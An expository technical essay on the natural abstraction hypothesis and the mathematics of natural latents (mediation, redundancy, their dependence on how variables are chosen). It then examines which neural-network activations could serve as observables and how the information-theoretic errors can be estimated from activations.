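# Which variables of a neural network should serve as observables in tests of natural abstraction

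## What is a natural latent, and why does it need a list of observables?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different kinds of minds, including human brains and artificial neural networks, come to use roughly the same concepts when they learn about the same world. If it is right, a person and a network that both had to predict what happens in a forest would each end up with something close to the concept of a tree, without needing to get it from the other. The hypothesis comes from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

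*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the conjecture into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a metal gear contains a huge number of atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learning systems end up using approximately the same summaries.

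Natural abstraction is relevant to alignment because people express their values in terms of things like trees, cars and other people, not particle positions. Giving an AI system a goal therefore requires referring to human concepts, which is much easier if the system already has them.

Trained networks are well suited to testing convergence because an experimenter can read every number that a network computes. The experimenter can then train a second network from scratch on the same data and read that one too, which is impossible with two people. The hypothesis concerns the structures that a system uses internally, so the test has to compare more than outputs. Two systems can agree on every prediction while working in different ways. In a simple example from the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob models the same numbers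 with a large, complicated neural net. They would give the same odds on the next number, but that doesn't show whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to the bias of Alice's die.

Answering that requires a definition of "the same concept" that doesn't depend on how either model is built. The theory of natural latents is the main attempt to provide one. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, lists the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions separately from the claim that a particular mathematical description fits those abstractions. The first claim could be true and the second false, so a network could fail a test built on the mathematics and still share many concepts with people.

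### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models contain observables $X_1, X_2$, which both agents can see. To explain why the observables are statistically dependent, each agent adds a latent, a variable that neither of them sees directly. The agents agree on the joint distribution $P[X_1, X_2]$, but Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ may have nothing obvious in common.

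Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, as long as it explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Bob's model then contains her concept, in the sense that anyone who knew the value of his latent could work out the value of hers.

"Explains the connection" has an exact meaning here, which is the first of the two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables when they are independent given $\Lambda$:

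$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

In other words, once you know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ doesn't help you guess $X_2$. Real cases rarely fit this exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error $\epsilon_{med}$. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure, in bits, of how far one distribution is from another) between the true distribution and the factored one above. With two observables, it equals $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given $\Lambda$.

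The second condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant over the observables when each of them alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{red} \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda$ once $X_i$ is known. In the exact case, $\epsilon_{red}$ is zero and each observable alone determines $\Lambda$.

A natural latent meets both conditions, exactly or within a stated error. Either is easy to meet alone. A latent that copies $X_1$ mediates perfectly, since nothing about $X_1$ remains to be learned, and a latent that always takes the same value is perfectly redundant, since there is nothing to determine. Meeting both is harder because mediation is easier to achieve when the latent contains more information, while redundancy is easier when it contains less.

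The standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a closed container. Divide the gas into chunks, each small compared to the container but holding a great many molecules, and let $X_i$ be the detailed state of the molecules in chunk $i$. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant over the chunks. The molecules move chaotically, so nearly all other information about a chunk is lost before it can affect a distant one. The detailed states of two chunks that are not too close together are therefore approximately independent given the temperature, which means that temperature approximately mediates between them. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, instead uses the states of a gas at different times as the observables, and the natural latent is then the average energy.

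### Why a natural latent carries over from one agent to another

The central theorem connects the two conditions. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with error $\epsilon_{med}$, and suppose a second latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same two observables with error $\epsilon_{red}$. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

so the mediator determines the redundant latent, up to a small remaining uncertainty. The intuition is short. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is part of what they share, and all of what they share goes through $\Lambda$.

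Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* has an algebraic proof instead, and in that language the case of two observables takes only a few lines. Begin by splitting the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that it would leave:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1)$$

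The last term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, because extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, and redundancy caps that at $\epsilon_{red}$. As for the first term, $\Lambda'$ alone cannot share more with $X_1$ than $\Lambda'$ and $X_2$ share with it together:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2)$$

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$, which is another $\epsilon_{red}$. Adding all the terms gives the bound.

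Because a natural latent is redundant, every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator itself, so it determines every other redundant latent and is the largest of them. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling, which is the precise sense in which two minds could share a concept. In the approximate case, the entropy of each latent given the other is bounded.

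It also solves Alice's problem. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of his. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob can choose any latent that mediates. He could choose a copy of $X_1$, which always mediates, and then Alice's latent would have to be a function of $X_1$. The same holds for $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

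The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the function can be, so Bob's network might contain Alice's concept only in a form that nobody could practically extract. The theorem also doesn't show that either agent will use a natural latent where one exists. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend towards the smallest mediator, and that a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs will tend towards the largest redundant latent. This seems plausible but is unproven, and experiments on trained networks would have to check it.

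### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1000 flips. The two batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$.

The bias mediates between the batches exactly, since the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch serves as the redundant latent. The first batch determines it, and the second batch very nearly does, because a coin that lands mostly heads in one batch will usually do so in the next. The second batch leaves the median uncertain only when the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either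 way, so roughly 6% of the possible biases leave about one bit of uncertainty in the median.

With $\epsilon_{med} = 0$ and $\epsilon_{red} \approx 0.058$, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero because the first batch determines its own median, so keeping the two errors separate in the proof above tightens the bound to about 0.058 bits. A direct estimate of the entropy of the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

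The median is not a natural latent. If Carol knows that heads won, a first batch with 900 heads should still make her expect about 900 in the second, so the batches remain strongly dependent. They share close to four bits of information in all, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The bias mediates perfectly, but a batch of 1000 flips doesn't determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from a single batch but leaves some dependence between batches. Rounded to the nearest sixteenth or so, it misses each condition by about half a bit. Whether that counts as "approximately natural" depends on how much error is acceptable.

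### When an exact natural latent exists

If $\Lambda$ is redundant over two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ with no error, then $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call this equality a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation also requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent given $\Lambda$, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

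We can write the joint distribution as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$ and a column for each value of $X_2$. For an exact natural latent, the nonzero entries must fall into separate blocks, and the latent is the label of the block. No two blocks can share a row or column, and within each block the row must carry no information about the column.

Most distributions have no exact natural latent. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time are an example. All four combinations occur, so the only quantity that one can always compute from either bit is a constant, and a constant does not explain why the bits agree. The approximate latents are also poor. The constant has a mediation error of about 0.53 bits, and a copy of the first bit has a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits, which are large errors for variables that hold only one bit each. Any test on real data will test approximate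 naturality, and the size of the error matters as much as whether a latent exists.

An older, weaker version of redundancy, called "stochastic", lets the latent contain some random noise. It requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds no information about $\Lambda$. For a while it was unclear how much the choice between the two versions mattered, because an earlier proof connecting them had an invalid step. Lorell (2026), *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a new proof in Lean, a system in which a computer verifies each step. It shows that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists over two observables, a deterministic one also exists, with a total error at most 1771 times as large. Commenters on the post soon reduced the constant to 96. With that constant, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with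 an error of at most about one bit, which is not much use in practice, though numerical searches suggest that the true constant is near 2.

### The list that everyone has to agree on

All of this takes $X_1$ and $X_2$ as given. Wentworth and Lorell call it crucial that the agents "can agree (or converge) on *some* way to break up X" into separate observables. The agents may disagree about other parts of the world, but they must both recognise at least two of the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these variables as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it.

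Dividing a gas into regions of space is a fairly uncontroversial way to choose observables. But the choice matters even in the coin example. If Carol lists her 2000 flips as 2000 separate observables, no single flip comes close to determining the median, so redundancy fails. Critics have objected to this dependence on the choice of variables. The problem is worse for a trained network, because it has a very large number of intermediate quantities and the theory gives no rule for choosing which of them are the observables.

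A neural network is a long calculation governed by numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. The calculation proceeds in stages called layers, and a neuron is one of the coordinates that the architecture defines for a layer's activations. Activations become random variables in the theory's sense when an experimenter draws the inputs at random from a dataset.

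Most current language models are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A token position is a place in that sequence, and the transformer keeps separate activations for each one. Each position has a residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers often find single neurons hard to interpret, so they train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE feature is one direction in that dictionary, together with how strongly it is active on an input. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks from the same data.

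The candidates for $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are then:

- the individual neurons of a layer;
- SAE features, each with its strength on a given input;
- token positions, with the residual stream at one place in the text as $X_1$ and at another place as $X_2$;
- layers, with an early stage of the calculation as one observable and a later stage as another;
- whole networks trained from different seeds, each contributing all its activations on the same input as one observable;
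- parts of the data outside the network, such as two regions of an image or two halves of a document.

Only the last of these matches the arrangement in the theorem, where the observables are parts of the world and the latents belong to the agents' models. The others treat activations, which would ordinarily be part of the agent, as the observables. The theorem allows this because it holds for any random variables. However, a natural latent over the neurons of one layer is something that any two agents modelling those neurons would share, and two agents that had learned about forests would not necessarily share it.

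## How does a natural latent change when the variables are redrawn?

Many different sets of variables can describe the same data. For example, two particles can be described by their positions, or by their midpoint and the displacement from one to the other, and either description can be converted into the other without losing information. A natural latent survives such a conversion if each observable is recoded separately, but it can disappear if the new variables mix the observables. Mixing can also produce a natural latent where there was none.

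### Recoding one observable at a time

Suppose an experimenter replaces $X_1$ with $g_1(X_1)$ and $X_2$ with $g_2(X_2)$, where both functions are invertible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Anyone who knows the new value of an observable can work out the old one, so for every latent $\Lambda$

$$H(\Lambda \mid g_i(X_i)) = H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \quad\text{and}\quad I(g_1(X_1); g_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda) = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

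These quantities are the redundancy and mediation errors, so neither error changes. The same argument applies to any number of observables. In the table of the joint distribution, the recoding only relabels rows and columns, and the blocks remain.

The functions can be as complicated as you like. Encrypting $X_1$ with a fixed key leaves both errors exactly the same, although nobody without the key could find the latent in the encrypted variable.

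Recodings that lose information also have predictable effects. For example, rounding $X_1$ cannot increase the mediation error, because the rounded value shares no more information with $X_2$ than the original did. Rounding also cannot reduce the redundancy error, because the rounded value provides no more information about $\Lambda$ than the original did.

Researchers often change the basis of a network layer, the set of directions along which they read its activations as separate numbers. An invertible change of basis affects neither condition if the whole layer is one observable, because it changes only how that observable's values are written. If each neuron is a separate observable, the same change usually combines several observables into each new variable, and the guarantee no longer applies.

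### Recodings that mix observables

Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with only the green ones. Bob then adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because each picture contains all of them and the pictures are independent given the green lines.

We can shrink the project to three independent fair bits. Let $B$ stand for the green lines and $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the two sets of purple lines, so that

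$$X_1 = (B, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (B, N_2)$$

and $B$ is an exact natural latent. Now describe the same project by Alice's whole picture and Bob's purple lines, which gives the observables $(B, N_1)$ and $N_2$. Nothing is lost, because all three bits are still there. But the new observables are independent, so the only latent that meets both conditions is a constant, which carries no information. $B$ still mediates, but its redundancy error has gone from zero to one bit, because $N_2$ is no help in guessing $B$. The eight equally likely outcomes used to form two separate blocks in a four-by-four table, and they now fill a four-by-two table completely.

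Redrawing the variables can also create a natural latent. Two independent fair bits $N_1$ and $N_2$ share no information. If we recode them as two new observables, $N_1$ and the pair $(N_1, N_2)$, then $N_1$ becomes an exact natural latent, because each observable determines it and the two are independent given $N_1$.

Any function $F$ of a body of data $X$, such as whether a photograph has an even number of bright pixels, can be made an exact natural latent. If one observable is $F$ and the other is the whole of $X$, both determine $F$, and they are independent given $F$. This makes $F$ a trivial natural latent, meaning one that meets both conditions because of how someone chose the observables, whatever the network has learned. An experimenter who is free to search through recodings will therefore always find one that passes.

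With continuous variables, a simple rotation can be enough to remove what two observables share. Take two jointly Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with equal variance and correlation $\rho = 0.9$. They share

$$I(X_1; X_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - \rho^2) \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new variables $(X_1 + X_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(X_1 - X_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair shares nothing. The loss is gradual: after a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the two variables share

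$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1 - \rho^2 \sin^2 2\theta}{1 - \rho^2}$$

bits, which is still about 0.8 at 22.5 degrees.

The original pair had no exact natural latent. Every combination of values is possible, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation. But the rotation also removes any useful approximate one. A constant mediates with an error equal to everything the observables share. Putting a constant in the place of the mediator in the central theorem therefore gives

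$$H(\Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2) + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

for any latent that is redundant to within $\epsilon_{red}$. After the rotation, the first term is zero, so a latent that is redundant to within 0.01 bits can hold at most 0.02 bits. Run backwards, the same example creates shared information, since an experimenter who started from the independent pair could rotate it into one that shares 1.2 bits. However many variables there are, if they are jointly Gaussian, some rotation makes them all independent. Statisticians find it with principal component analysis.

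### Merging observables

An experimenter can also keep the same variables but group them into observables differently. Merging observables never makes either condition harder to meet. The merged observable contains all its members, so it determines $\Lambda$ at least as well as any of them did, and $\Lambda$ no longer has to account for dependence between them.

If a list of observables has an exact natural latent, merging the observables into two or more groups leaves that latent unchanged, up to relabelling. The original latent still meets both conditions over the groups, and any two natural latents over the same observables are equivalent.

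Splitting observables offers no such guarantee. Suppose we add a third observable $X_3 = N_3$, another independent fair bit, to $X_1 = (B, N_1)$ and $X_2 = (B, N_2)$. Then there is no exact natural latent, because $X_3$ doesn't determine $B$ and a constant doesn't explain why $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree. Merging $X_3$ with either of the others makes $B$ a natural latent again. If we instead merge $X_1$ with $X_2$, the bit they share is inside one observable, and the only natural latent is a constant.

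The natural latent of a physical system also depends on the choice of variables. Wentworth and Lorell describe two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Near equilibrium, the two gases have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. The natural latent over separated chunks of gas in the first piston is the pressure together with that piston's temperature, while the natural latent over the two pistons is the pressure alone. I don't think this counts against the theory, because asking what the parts of one piston have in common is different from asking what the two pistons have in common. But the experimenter has to know which question they are asking when they choose observables.

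### Redundancy in every observable, or in all but one

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider 1000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. As with Carol's coin, the bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly, but it badly fails the redundancy condition if each roll is a separate observable.

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, under which the observables must still determine the latent when any one of them is left out. The die's bias approximately satisfies this condition, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it as all 1000. The strong condition requires each observable to determine the latent on its own. With only two observables, the conditions are the same, because leaving out either one means the other must determine the latent alone.

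The weak condition gives weaker guarantees. Its error bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as $X_1$ and the other 500 as $X_2$. Each half gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, and the two-observable theorem applies.

A numerical test in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* measures the difference. A hidden quantity $\theta$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise whose standard deviation is half that of $\theta$. The test uses the stochastic version of redundancy, so the error is the information about $\theta$ that the remaining measurements would add. This error is 2.14 bits for a single measurement and 0.03 bits for any 23 measurements together.

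These figures are easy to check, because $n$ such measurements contain $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 4n)$ bits about $\theta$. That is 1.16 bits for one measurement and 3.30 bits for all 24, so a single measurement misses 2.14 bits. If the measurements are grouped into two sets of 12, each set misses only about 0.49 bits. More data would not shrink this gap, because doubling the number of measurements roughly halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit. The error of 0.03 bits under the weak condition is also more significant than it looks, since 24 errors of that size add up to about 0.73 bits.

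Parity shows a worse problem with the weak condition. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $N_3$ be their parity, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of the three bits determine the third, but one bit alone gives no information about either of the others. Under the weak condition, the list of all three bits is an exact natural latent, because any two bits determine the list and the bits are all fixed, and therefore independent, given the list. Under the strong condition, only a constant is redundant, and a constant fails mediation by one bit, so there is no exact natural latent. Similarly, if a string of 1000 bits is random except that its parity is even, that one constraint is enough to make the entire string a natural latent under the weak condition.

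Grouping works for the die because almost any division into large halves gives nearly the same bias, but it doesn't work for the three bits. Merging the first two bits gives a pair of observables whose natural latent is $N_3$. Merging the last two gives $N_1$, and merging the first and last gives $N_2$. Any two of these latents are independent, so the natural latent here depends entirely on how the experimenter groups the bits.

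In the die example, the observed frequencies of the faces are not as good a latent as the bias. Wentworth and Lorell show that they fail both conditions when each roll is an observable. The reason resembles parity, since someone who knows the exact frequencies and all but one of the rolls can work out the missing roll. This is possible because the last digits of the frequencies depend on every roll. An estimate of the bias with a little random noise added avoids the problem, because the noise hides those digits.

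Copying variables can defeat the weak condition too. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* is an appendix to the 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme by Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan. It considers a list in which every variable appears exactly twice. All of the data is then redundant, because leaving out any one variable still leaves its copy. Requiring information to survive the loss of several variables at once would deal with exact copies, but someone would have to choose the number of variables. Lang, Jenner and Chan add that real systems may be full of uninteresting couplings between nearby variables, which would make information redundant in much the same way.

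For most everyday concepts, the right condition probably lies between weak and strong. In a discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's essay, one of the two notes that nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, but anyone could still recognise it with far more than one atom missing. Perhaps most random samples of 2% of the atoms should be enough. The simple version of this idea fails because parity-like tricks can spread information across the variables so that any 2% of them recovers it and any smaller set reveals nothing. These tricks need each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much each can hold might rule them out, but this is a guess.

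### Does physics pick out the variables?

One of the main criticisms Lang, Jenner and Chan made in 2023 was that every definition of natural abstraction Wentworth had proposed depended on how the system was divided into variables. They described a case where two reasonable divisions produce different results, though they accepted that the dependence would do little harm if all reasonable divisions produced the same result.

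Two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin. If the observables are their positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If the observables are the centre of mass and the distance from one particle to the other, only the centre of mass reveals it. Physicists commonly use both descriptions. Apart from a change of scale, converting between them is the same 45-degree rotation as in the Gaussian example.

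Suppose a fair coin decides the side, and each particle is then equally likely to be anywhere within one unit of the origin on that side. The positions share exactly one bit of information, and the side is an exact natural latent. The centre of mass and the distance between the particles still share about 0.44 bits, because the particles can be far apart only when their centre of mass is about half a unit from the origin. But no exact natural latent captures any of this shared information, since a small distance is compatible with every centre of mass.

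Wentworth replied that the local, causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and the senses of an evolving agent wouldn't normally mix them either. Each patch could still be described in different ways, but he argued that this doesn't matter. The invariance result supports him, because if everyone agrees on the patches, any invertible redescription within each patch leaves both conditions unchanged.

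One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the Ising model, also supports him. It is a toy model of a magnet, a square grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Single magnets are bad observables because neighbours influence each other directly, but large chunks that are far apart work well. When the magnets align strongly, the natural latent is the direction most of them point in. When they align only weakly, distant chunks are nearly independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. Many different choices of chunks give approximately the same latent, which is the stability the critics wanted.

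Jenner objected that describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems very reasonable, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. He also doubted that one could safely allow all local changes of variables, because changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves many variables.

Reversible local steps can destroy an agreement between opposite ends of a row of bits. Suppose the bits in a long row are all independent and fair, except that the last is a copy of the first. Going from left to right, we replace each bit after the first with the parity of itself and the new value of the bit on its left. Each step is reversible and involves only two neighbours. At the end, the last bit is the parity of the whole original row. The two copies cancel out in that parity, so the last bit is now independent of the first.

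I think Lang, Jenner and Chan are right that the two conditions can't select the variables, so something else has to. Wentworth has a plausible way to select them in the physical world, but he hasn't shown that the choices it leaves open are harmless. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's mathematical essay similarly expects locality to settle most of what matters, but accepts that spacetime can still be divided more or less finely. Defending Wentworth by calling the centre of mass a summary of the particles, and so a candidate latent rather than an observable, already assumes that the particles are the right variables to start with.

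### What could play the part of locality in a network?

In a set of slides, Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant "far away". He adds that, empirically, "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". To apply this to a network, an experimenter needs some idea of which activations are close together.

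A fully connected layer has no built-in distance between its neurons. Each neuron can receive input from every neuron in the previous layer and send output to every neuron in the next, so no two neurons are nearer to each other than any other two. Their order is also arbitrary, since an experimenter can shuffle them and rearrange the weights to match without changing the function the network computes. The residual stream at a single token position likewise has no built-in distance between its coordinates.

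The experimenter could invent a distance, for example by treating strongly correlated neurons as close and merging them into groups. But grouping them this way puts their dependence inside the groups and leaves less dependence between groups for any latent to explain, so the mediation error falls whether or not the network has learned a concept.

Some parts of a network do have an order that the experimenter didn't choose. Layers follow one another, token positions follow the text, and convolutional networks, which mostly process images, arrange their activations on a grid. Each activation in a convolutional layer depends directly on only a small neighbourhood of the layer below. But stacking these layers composes overlapping local operations, much as Jenner described, and after enough layers one activation can depend on the whole image. In a transformer, attention usually lets each position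 depend directly on every earlier one, so positions that are far apart in the text can be close together in the computation.

Wentworth's point about the senses applies more directly to a network's inputs, since neighbouring pixels come from neighbouring parts of a scene. Within a layer, the best reason to treat the neurons as the right variables is that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and most rotations of the layer would not commute with that function. But the function doesn't make any neuron close to or far from another.

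## How can the two conditions be measured on activations?

After choosing two sets of activations as $X_1$ and $X_2$, an experimenter has to estimate the errors in mediation and redundancy, which are mutual informations and entropies, from a finite number of inputs. Every practical estimate requires choosing how finely to distinguish activation values. Rewriting an observable in new coordinates leaves the true errors unchanged, but it can change the estimates a great deal.

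### Activations have no randomness of their own

A trained network normally computes the same activations every time for a given input, so all the randomness in $X_1$ and $X_2$ comes from the choice of input. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely inputs and each observable takes a different value on every one of them. This is usually true when each observable is a whole layer, because two different images almost never produce exactly the same activations across a layer. Each observable then identifies the input, so the two share $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is 15.9 bits, regardless of which layers are chosen or whether the network has been trained.

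The identity of the input is then an exact natural latent, because each observable determines it and the observables no longer vary once it is known. It is trivial and, up to relabelling, the only exact one. The digit an image shows is perfectly redundant here, but it holds at most 3.3 bits, so it misses mediation by at least 12.6 bits.

Collecting more data only raises the total. If the inputs vary continuously, the shared information can be infinite. For example, if one activation is always exactly twice another, every extra decimal place of the first gives another decimal place of the second, without limit. The same happens between an early layer and a later one if the later layer takes a continuous range of values. Two single neurons often avoid this problem, since neither determines the other. The problem is therefore worst for large observables, which are also most likely to satisfy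 redundancy. Computers store activations with limited precision, which makes the measured value finite but dependent on the number format.

This problem arose in an earlier dispute. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer of a small network kept about its input, after dividing each neuron's range into equal bins. They found that the layers first gained information and then lost it, and they took this loss to explain why networks work on new data. Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2018) found that the loss depended largely on the type of neuron. It appeared in neurons whose output levels off at both ends of its range, where many inputs fall into the same bin, but generally not in the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

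Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) explained that the true information in such networks is typically either infinite or a constant that depends only on the dataset. Binning had measured how tightly a layer clustered its inputs. This clustering is a real property of the network, but it depends on the distances between activations, which do not affect mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues instead studied networks with random noise added to the activations, which made the information finite and able to change during training.

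### Bins and noise

Binning each coordinate separately makes the result depend on the basis. Suppose a yes-or-no concept sets $d$ to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and a layer, treated as one observable, has two neurons with values $s + d$ and $s - d$, where $s$ varies evenly over a wide range. With bins one unit wide, the two neurons fall in different bins only 20% of the time. The bins reveal the concept only in those cases, so the estimated redundancy error is 0.8 bits. If the experimenter first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is the difference between the neurons divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Its sign gives the concept, so a bin edge at zero reduces the error to zero.

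Adding Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction avoids this, because rotation doesn't change the noise's distribution. But the measured information then depends on the activation's scale. A noisy copy of a Gaussian activation carries half a bit of information about the original if the noise and the activation have equal variance, and 3.3 bits if the activation is made ten times larger while the noise stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing the function the network computes.

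The experimenter could rescale each neuron to unit variance, but the result would again depend on the basis. Rescaling the whole layer so that every direction has unit variance removes both problems. But it also weights every direction equally, including those the network barely uses.

Like rounding, independent noise can only lower the mediation error and raise the redundancy error. With enough noise, a constant passes both tests.

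Even a little noise can remove an exact natural latent. In an example from *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an essay from June 2026, $X_2$ copies a fair bit $X_1$, except that 1% of the time it is an independent fair bit instead. This noise lowers the mutual information only from 1 to 0.955 bits, but it shrinks the largest latent that both observables determine exactly from one bit to zero.

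Its sequel, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how small the two errors can be for jointly Gaussian observables with correlation $\rho$. If the best latent leaves a correlation $r$ unexplained, the errors are

$$\epsilon_{med} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2), \qquad \epsilon_{red} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}$$

This uses the stochastic version of redundancy, and the deterministic error can only be larger. Making the two errors equal gives about 0.18 bits each at $\rho = 0.9$, and about 0.21 bits as $\rho$ approaches 1. At $\rho = 1$, the observables are identical and both errors can be zero. So if two activations are identical and Gaussian, adding even a little independent noise to them raises the lowest achievable error from zero to about a fifth of a bit.

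The essay's conclusion that noise sets an error floor for every shared concept is too strong outside the Gaussian case. If each observable is a shared value of $+1$ or $-1$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the shared value mediates exactly, and either observable determines it to within a thousandth of a bit. Added noise therefore makes a concept that divides inputs into well-separated clusters look more natural than one that varies smoothly, such as the brightness of a scene.

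The essay also derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution, again with the stochastic errors:

$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

This gives the experimenter a useful check. If separate estimates of the five terms don't balance, at least one of them is wrong.

### What a probe can and can't establish

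Another approach is to limit how the experimenter may read the activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. If a probe on $X_i$ predicts $\Lambda$ well on new inputs, $X_i$ must contain most of $\Lambda$.

For a yes-or-no latent, a probe that is wrong a fraction $p$ of the time guarantees, by Fano's inequality, that

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

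A yes-or-no latent holds one bit if both answers are equally common. A probe with 95% accuracy leaves at most 0.29 bits of it undetermined. Suppose such probes exist for both observables and some other latent mediates perfectly between them. The bound in Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem counts the redundancy error twice, so the mediator could leave up to 0.57 bits undetermined, which is more than half the concept. At 99% accuracy, the bound is about 0.16 bits. Lowering it to 0.01 bits would require about 99.96% accuracy.

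The probe's stated probabilities can give a tighter bound. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to the correct answer on 90% of inputs, and on the rest it assigns even odds to two answers and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, but the average uncertainty is only 0.1 bits. In general, the probe's average logarithmic loss in bits on new inputs is an upper bound on the redundancy error, apart from sampling error.

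Redundancy can hold even when a probe performs poorly, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't decode. A linear probe, which separates activations with a flat boundary, can adjust its weights to compensate for any rotation or rescaling. But if the concept is whether exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is on, no flat boundary classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, even though the activations determine the answer. More flexible probes can find such concepts, but an unrestricted probe can fit almost any labels, even on an untrained network.

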